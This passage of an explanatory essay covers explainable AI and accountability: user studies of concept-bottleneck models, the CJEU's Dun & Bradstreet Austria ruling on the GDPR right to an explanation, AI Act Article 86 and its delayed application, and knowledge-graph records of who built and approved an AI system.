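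The concepts did help with emails that the model misclassified. People who saw only the model's answer judged 55 per cent of these emails correctly, while people who also saw fixed concepts judged 68 per cent correctly (p = 0.047). The published averages imply that both groups judged roughly 87 per cent of the emails correctly when the model was right. So the concepts seem to have reduced over-reliance on the model without making people more likely to reject good advice.

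There was no such benefit with the sparrows. By the same calculation, people working alone were right about roughly 70 per cent of the sparrows that the model misclassified, compared with about 55 per cent for people who saw the model's answer and 50 per cent for those who also saw fixed concepts. Rounding makes these estimates imprecise, and the differences were not statistically significant, but they don't suggest that fixed concepts protected people from the model's mistakes. With editable concepts, the figure was 60 per cent.

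About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Those who did were 86 per cent accurate on the sparrows, significantly higher than people shown only the answer (p = 0.049). This comparison is no longer fully randomised, because people who choose to edit may also be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out people who never edited made no difference with emails. That weakens the objection, but care may matter more when telling apart two unfamiliar birds.

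People edited wrong concepts more often than right ones: 33 per cent of the time versus 5 per cent for sparrows, and 22 per cent versus 9 per cent for emails. But they left most of the wrong ones unchanged, even though the researchers had chosen sparrow photographs that showed every concept and had checked the labels by hand.

Bogani and colleagues advise developers to use concept bottlenecks for tasks that people find difficult, with concepts that are easy to identify. The sparrow results fit this advice, but the clearest reduction in over-reliance came in the email task, which was familiar and used subjective concepts such as "time pressure". The two experiments also differed in their models and materials, so comparing them cannot show which of these conditions matters.

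In the sparrow experiment, people who edited concepts classified the birds more accurately than those who saw only the answer, but they were less inclined to say that the system could outperform a human novice. Judging the system by trust ratings would therefore have been misleading, and a developer who aimed for higher trust might have removed the editing feature.

### A fair test of the parrot report

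None of these experiments tested an ontology. Bogani and colleagues' design would suit OCCAM, because every group with AI support received answers from the same model and the researchers knew which answers were wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a similar design for written explanations in fact-checking. Participants received correct or incorrect verdicts from an AI system, with or without an explanation, and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research, so choosing to use an incorrect verdict was a direct sign of over-reliance.

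For OCCAM, researchers could divide participants into four groups and show them all the classifier's answers to new photographs. Three groups would also read reports, based on plain text, JSON or the ontology respectively, and the fourth would read none. Participants would then judge whether each answer was right. If half the answers were wrong, anyone who accepted or rejected them all would score 50 per cent. Participants could also predict whether the classifier would still recognise a macaw with its beak hidden, and the researchers could check each prediction by running the classifier.

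## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

Researchers can check an explanation of a classifier by rerunning it, but a person rejected by a company's software usually cannot. She has to ask the company, and the law determines how much it must tell her. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case concerned an Austrian woman, known only as CK, who wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her not creditworthy. Yet the information D&B later gave CK showed her credit standing as very good.

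### How the case reached the CJEU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a company is allowed to make such a decision, the person can usually ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the result. She also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, cites an earlier CJEU ruling, from 2023, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when granting or refusing a contract. A credit agency can therefore be required to give the explanation even if it only supplies the score.

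CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose the logic behind her assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her, and lost in October 2019. The company had given CK a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, but the court found that she could not tell from this how D&B had arrived at the score. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, declined to do so, although D&B had told CK nothing more.

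CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what D&B should have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could verify this, the expert also wanted D&B to list scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure. It worried that if nobody could check an explanation, a company could give a false one.

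### What the company must explain

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must make clear which of their data the company used. A company cannot avoid this duty by arguing that its system is too complex. The court derived these requirements from the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest a decision. They can't do so effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

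Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A complete printout of a network's weights would fail for the same reason. For credit profiles, the CJEU suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company might say that it would have accepted the applicant if she had lived at her address for a year longer.

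If the Vienna court confirms that the assessment that led to the refusal differed from the favourable one D&B described to CK, D&B must also explain why. This is the ruling's clearest protection against an explanation that merely sounds plausible. However, the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. It required something like the agreement in the loan example, but it set no test for whether an explanation matches the system and did not specify how much mismatch is acceptable.

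The ruling does not require companies to use interpretable models either. A company can rerun an opaque model with altered inputs to find out how different data would have changed a result. Named factors or rules may make the explanation easier to produce, but companies without them have the same duty to explain.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret can't decide for itself to withhold it. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and determines how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list. Austrian law had denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that this was incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case. The applicant may receive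 only part of the information, and an official or judge may be able to check a formula that the applicant never sees, but the applicant should not be refused all information.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right belongs to anyone affected by a decision that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. The article excludes the annex's critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

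| | GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those based solely on automated processing | Those based on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person makes the final decision |
| Who must explain | The controller, which determines how and why to process the personal data | The deployer, which uses the AI system |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

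Article 86 matters most when an employee makes the decision with a system's help, because the GDPR right may not apply. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. According to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. In a case like CK's, the phone operator and D&B could also dispute which of them was the deployer, because the operator made the decision but D&B ran the software.

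### When Article 86 takes effect

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set out the duties of the organisations that make or use them. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

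Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus neither amends nor postpones it. It formally took effect on 2 August 2026, when, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable.

People probably cannot rely on the right before December 2027, because it depends on a system being high-risk and the rules for classifying systems do not yet apply. A claimant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. But the Omnibus also rewrote Article 111, which covers older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the Chapter III date, the Act now applies to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. The Act's outright bans are the only exception. This limit covers every high-risk system now in use.

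Article 111 could also delay the right for much longer. If a lender introduces a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The Omnibus's preamble extends the exemption to further units of the same model sold later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders have no such deadline. The CJEU has yet to test this interpretation. CK's right under the GDPR does not depend on any of these dates.

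The CJEU has already received questions about Article 86 in two cases. In one, a Bulgarian phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that the customer argued Article 86 covered the company's automatic calculation of his fees. In the other, described by EU Law Radar, the question is whether it is enough for an expert to have verified the AI system's result using professional skill and experience. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that neither case could yet succeed under Article 86. The phone customer might struggle even after December 2027, because ordinary phone billing does not appear to be among the uses in Annex III.

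### Two explanations of one refusal

Neither right comes with a technical standard, so it is uncertain how courts would treat the explanations that structured systems produce. The following example is analysis, not settled law. Suppose a phone operator's software refuses a contract to a woman with a regular income and no debts because she moved house last month.

In one version, the software adds up named factors and a residual. It gives her 2 points as a long-standing customer and 1 for her income, subtracts 1 for a late bill, and adds a residual of −4. The total is −2, and the operator refuses anyone below zero.

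She can contest the late bill, but removing that term would raise her score only to −1. The named factors add up to +2, so the residual decided the outcome. Her best argument under the GDPR is that the operator has not told her which of her data it used, because the list does not mention her address. The operator could reply that a concise explanation has to leave something out. That defence would be reasonable if the residual were too small to change the result, but here it did change the result. Under Article 86, she could argue that the largest contribution to the score must be one of the "main elements" of the decision. Until the operator explains the residual, though, she can object only that the explanation is incomplete, not that penalising people for moving is unfair.

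In the other version, the software follows a rule to refuse anyone who has an unpaid debt or has lived at the current address for less than three months. A neural network maps the applicant's records to the condition that holds. The network is wrongly grounded, like the driving model that labelled pedestrians as red lights, and outputs "unpaid debt" for both conditions. The woman receives a short, readable trace: "unpaid debt: yes, therefore refuse".

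She knows that she has no debts, so she can contest this immediately. The GDPR also gives her a right to correct inaccurate data about herself, and the CJEU's ruling indicates that her right of access extends to data a company has generated about her. But if an employee changes "yes" to "no", the software will accept her, which breaches the operator's own policy, and it will still report a false debt for the next person who has just moved. She still can't challenge the three-month rule, because the trace omits it. An applicant who had both moved recently and left a debt unpaid would have no reason to suspect a fault.

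The procedure is better read as starting with her personal data, though the operator might argue that the trace describes the procedure because the rule did run. If the procedure starts with her data, the trace is wrong, because it lists a debt when the network relied on the date of her move.

The CJEU's suggestion about different personal data would help in both versions, as long as the operator alters her records and reruns the whole system. Changing only the concept "unpaid debt" to "no" would turn the refusal into an acceptance and seem to confirm the false explanation. But her records contain no debt to remove, and dating her change of address a year earlier would get her accepted. In the first version, the same change would show that her address accounts for much of the residual. She could then contest the real reason. However, somebody has to think of trying that change, and neither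 explanation gives her a reason to ask for it.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge AI decisions effectively. If courts adopted that standard, neither the list nor the trace alone would be likely to meet it.

### Records of who decided what

An explanation of one refusal would not show who chose the three-month rule, or whether anyone tested the network before the operator began using it. *Using Knowledge Graphs to Unlock Practical Collection, Integration, and Audit* (Naja, Markovic and colleagues, 2022) proposes recording that information in a knowledge graph of how people built the system. Its premise is that people and organisations, not AI systems, should be accountable.

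Their design has two main parts. An accountability plan lists the steps that developers should record, such as splitting a dataset, training a model on one part and evaluating it on the other. An accountability trace records what happened at each step. In one of their examples, the trace shows that Alice trained a model, when she started and finished, and what she reported about its performance limits and gender bias. The design extends PROV-O, a web standard that records where things came from by linking things, activities and the people or organisations responsible for them.

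Two ontologies supply the vocabulary. The more general one, SAO, can represent a result and the pieces of information that describe it, but a program can't identify from this which piece describes a limitation. The second, RAInS, adds specific types for machine learning, including limitations, risks, intended uses and approvals. An auditor can then look up all of a model's recorded limitations and the name of the person who approved it. Each limitation is still ordinary text, so a person has to read it and judge whether it is serious.

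A program can also compare the trace with the plan and report that a required evaluation is missing, or that someone claims to have evaluated a model before it was built. People judge other conditions, such as whether the person who did a task had the right expertise.

Naja and colleagues compiled 127 questions to decide what the graph should hold. Most came from regulators, professional bodies and earlier research, and the researchers added others after studying self-driving cars, cancer image classifiers and loan approval. The added questions include who checked that a component complied with the law, who signed it off, and whether the developers departed from the design and why.

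The last of these questions can affect who is accountable. Naja and colleagues imagine that Alice designs a component and Bob builds it. If Bob follows a faulty design, Alice is accountable, and Bob may be too. If the design was sound and Bob's departure from it caused the errors, he alone is accountable. The finished component might look the same in both cases, so an auditor could not tell them apart from the software alone.

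### How far the records were tested

Naja and colleagues built a prototype set of tools, the Accountability Fabric, for planning, collecting and inspecting these records. They showed it to five legal experts in one workshop and ten computing and AI experts in another. Both groups thought a standard structure would help regulators and investigators who know little about AI. Participants also said the system could become burdensome, though they expected organisations to be able to adopt it efficiently. They were judging a demonstration and did not use the tools to investigate a real failure.

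The researchers also compared their ontologies with three established documentation formats: Datasheets for datasets, Model Cards for models, and FactSheets for whole AI services. They used 96 of their questions, leaving out those about human decisions, which the other formats were not designed to cover. They concluded that their system could record everything the other formats could, and more.

That result was nearly inevitable, because the researchers had designed the ontologies to answer these questions and two of them judged whether each format could do so. They acknowledge that they may have misread the other formats. The comparison also measures only whether a format has a place for an answer, not whether developers would fill it in truthfully or an auditor would find a fault sooner. A stronger practical argument for the graph is that a program can search it and flag gaps, which is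 difficult with a free-text report. The prototype can also import data from Google's Model Card software and display parts of the graph as a Model Card, so developers could keep the format they already use.

### What an auditor could learn without opening the model

For the operator in the example, a complete graph would show who proposed the three-month rule, who approved it, and which laws they checked it against. It would also show whether anyone had tested the network's reports of unpaid debts against real records, and whether a problem with people who had recently moved was already on file when the system was approved. The graph would show all this even if nobody could explain how the network works. If the plan required a test against real records and the trace contained none, a regulator would have evidence of a failure by a named person or team.

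A record of design changes could also have been useful in CK's case. D&B told her that it had weighted her data equally, but her assessment did not seem to fit that description. If D&B's developers had specified equal weights and later used others, the record would show who made the change and how they justified it. The company might be reluctant to show it to an applicant, but the CJEU's procedure would let an authority or court examine it.

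The graph depends on what people enter. If a developer writes "tested for errors in debt records" without running the test, the entry will still pass an automatic check that the field is complete. The auditor would at least know who made the statement and could ask for the results. A fault that nobody has noticed, such as the confusion between moving house and owing money, will not appear in the graph until someone finds it by testing the model.

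Naja and colleagues' ontologies also cover only how a system is designed and built, and the researchers left its deployment and operation to future work. A graph of this kind could describe the scoring system in detail without recording that CK was refused a contract. To investigate her case, an auditor would also need a log of the data the system received about her, the version that ran and the score it produced.
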